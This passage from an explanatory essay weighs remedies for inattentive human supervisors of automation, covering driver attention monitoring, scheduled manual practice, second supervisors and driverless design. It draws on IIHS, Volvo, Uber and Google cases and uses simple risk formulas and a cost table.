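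IIHS also studied 29 people who drove a Volvo with similar automation. Even those whose cars had the latest attention reminders were distracted more than 30% of the time they used the automation. Eye-tracking cameras are harder to fool than steering sensors, but a driver who is watching the road can still crash. In the Volvo test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), more than a quarter of drivers hit the obstacle even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road.

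Researchers have tried to find better signals. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used data on 54 of the Volvo drivers to develop an algorithm that predicts who will crash, and found three patterns of earlier behaviour associated with crashing. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* compares the direction of the driver's head with the positions of nearby cars and pedestrians. Seven people acting as safety drivers completed 25 laps in Sydney, and the system rated attention as low on 10 of the laps. Attention fell as people got used to the car. But the method sorts laps into a more attentive and a less attentive group, so "low" only means lower than on the other laps, and a low rating doesn't show that the driver would have missed a failure.

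Monitoring may lower m without changing how steeply m rises as failures become rarer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites an experiment in which people who knew they were on video found more targets overall, but rarity reduced detection as much as before. In the formula for the response exponent, that would mean a lower m₀ and the same a. The system would be safer at every failure rate, but the company would still lose part of the benefit of each improvement to the automation.

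Someone also has to act on the results of monitoring. Uber had a camera on each safety driver but seldom watched the recordings. Random checks would have shown how common phone use was, and drivers who knew about the checks would have had more reason to put their phones away.

### Giving the work back at intervals

A supervisor who regularly does the task by hand keeps his skill and has to look at what the machine is doing. In the invented model of fading skill, where skill lasts about a year, a supervisor who practises only when the automation fails mishandles 91% of failures that happen once in ten years. If he also has practice sessions that fully restore his skill, the share he mishandles depends almost entirely on how often he has them. He mishandles about 37% with yearly sessions, 12% with quarterly sessions and 4% with monthly sessions.

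Parasuraman and colleagues tested shorter intervals in another experiment with their cockpit simulation. Eighteen people did a task by hand for ten minutes, let software do it for ten, then took over again. They did not perform significantly worse after the automated period than before it. While the software was working, they reported 25% to 50% of its small irregularities, depending on the task. The experiment did not test whether manual work helps people catch later failures, and ten minutes is too short to lose a skill.

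Some evidence suggests that handing control back to drivers affects their attention. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, found that drivers who had to take over several times paid less attention to a tablet while the car drove itself, although the takeover requests added to their workload. The paper also cites a finding that drivers' eyes wandered more erratically when the automation switched off in response to distraction than when it switched off predictably. A company should therefore schedule manual driving in advance rather than impose it when drivers look away.

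Practicing manual driving on the road adds crash risk. Suppose supervised automation crashes a tenth as often as a person driving alone. If that person drives manually 5% of the time, total crashes rise by 45% unless the practice makes them a better supervisor. To break even, the practice would have to cut crashes in the supervised hours by almost half. The added risk grows as the automation improves, because each manual hour becomes more dangerous by comparison. Practicing in a simulator avoids this risk but takes up working time.

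Another option is for the person and the automation to share the task continuously. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* reports an IIHS study in which drivers were more likely to stay engaged if they could make small steering corrections without switching the system off. Sharing the steering gives drivers a little practice all the time, but small corrections in ordinary traffic don't prepare them for an emergency.

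### Adding a second person

A second supervisor will probably struggle with the same failures as the first. If each missed 30% of failures independently, together they would miss 9%. If the second instead misses 80% of what the first missed, together they miss 24%, and the company pays twice the wages to remove a fifth of the misses.

Experiments in which people search in pairs have given mixed results. In one cited by Chen and Howe, when one person missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the researchers who ran that experiment tried seven remedies, including pairs, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites another study in which pairs did help, but suggests that few employers could afford them.

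Each person may also check less because the other is there. In the small model of effort, the chance that two supervisors both miss a failure is exp(−k × (e₁ + e₂)), where e₁ and e₂ are their efforts. Whether more effort is worthwhile depends only on their combined effort, so together they put in as much as one would alone. In the earlier example, two drivers would put in 3.9 units between them and still miss 2% of failures.

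This assumes that each person bears the full loss from a miss and knows how hard the other is working. If they split the loss equally, they miss twice as many failures as one person who bears all of it. The experiments with pairs can't test this explanation, because they mostly measured what a pair found, not how hard each person looked. A company can weaken each checker's incentive to rely on the other by hiding their answers from each other and using planted failures to score them separately.

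A second person helps more if they do something different from the supervisor. They might use another source of information, or watch the supervisor instead of the road, as the second employee in Uber's test cars could have done.

### Designing without a supervisor

In 2012, Google let employees from outside its self-driving project use cars that drove themselves on motorways, provided they watched the road the whole time. Cameras showed that they soon stopped watching, and one turned round to search the back seat at 65 mph. Google gave up on a motorway system that relied on the car's owner to take over and set out to build a car that needs no driver. It still needed trained safety drivers for years of testing.

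Without a supervisor, every failure that the automation can't handle goes uncaught. In the example with alerts, the car failed 1,000 times per million hours, but the driver kept F at 78. If nothing replaced him, the car would have to fail about a thirteenth as often to be equally safe.

The car can replace part of his work by stopping safely when it detects a failure. If q is the probability that such a stop goes wrong, then

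F = λ × [c × q + (1 − c)].

If the car announces 90% of its failures and one stop in a hundred goes wrong, F is 109 per million hours, which is worse than with the driver. If it announces 95%, F is about 60, which is better than with the driver. The company could therefore remove the driver without making failures rarer, provided the car detects more of them. The formula leaves out the harm that a successful stop can cause, such as blocking an ambulance.

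A company also needs an absolute standard, because matching a poor supervised system is not enough. Suppose the aim is no more than one fatal crash per 92 million miles, the American figure that Zhao and colleagues use, and that one in a hundred unhandled failures kills someone. With q = 0.01, the car can fail no more than about once per 100,000 miles if c = 0.9, or about once per 18,000 miles if c = 0.99.

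A less ambitious design has the person drive and the machine act as backup. The backup then can't get bored, even if the driver goes years without making a mistake. IIHS compared police-reported crashes of Nissan Rogues in 17 US states and found that cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without either. Some of that difference may exist because buyers of the better-equipped cars were more careful drivers. IIHS found little evidence that supervised partial automation prevents crashes.

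### Daily failures, yearly failures and failures that almost never happen

The best remedy depends on how often the supervisor encounters a failure. The table compares three machines, each with its own supervisor, on the assumption that a second person costs $50,000 a year and cuts m from 0.2 to 0.1.

| | Fails daily | Fails yearly | Fails once a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures he meets in a year, real ones only | 365 | 1 | 0.01 |
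| The same with one planted each month | 377 | 13 | 12 |
| Misses that a second person prevents in a year | 36.5 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Cost per miss prevented | $1,370 | $500,000 | $50 million |

When the automation fails daily, planting test failures adds almost nothing, because the supervisor already gets plenty of practice and knows that another failure is coming. Misses are more likely to come from tiredness, too little time or other tasks. Earlier alerts and regular breaks address these causes, and a second person can be worth the cost. A company can also find out fairly easily what works by comparing hundreds of real failures before and after a change.

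When the automation fails once a year, the supervisor gets little practice and has little reason to expect trouble, so planted failures and regular manual work can help most. Planting one failure a month would give him 13 failures a year instead of one. If m depended on the frequency of planted failures as it did on that of real ones in the laboratory, with an exponent of about 0.4, it would fall to just over a third of its previous value. This estimate is optimistic because planted failures help mainly with real ones that resemble them. Attention monitoring is also useful, but the company has to check it against planted failures because real ones are rare.

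When failures almost never happen, spending $50 million on a second person for each miss prevented is worthwhile only if a miss would be a catastrophe. Practice can still maintain general skills, such as flying by hand. But drills can include only failures that someone has thought of, and the engineers who plan them are often the ones who designed the machine. If these engineers have thought of a failure, they can usually try to make the machine detect it and stop. Human backup is then mainly for failures they did not foresee, which the supervisor has never practised handling and which will probably not trigger an alarm.
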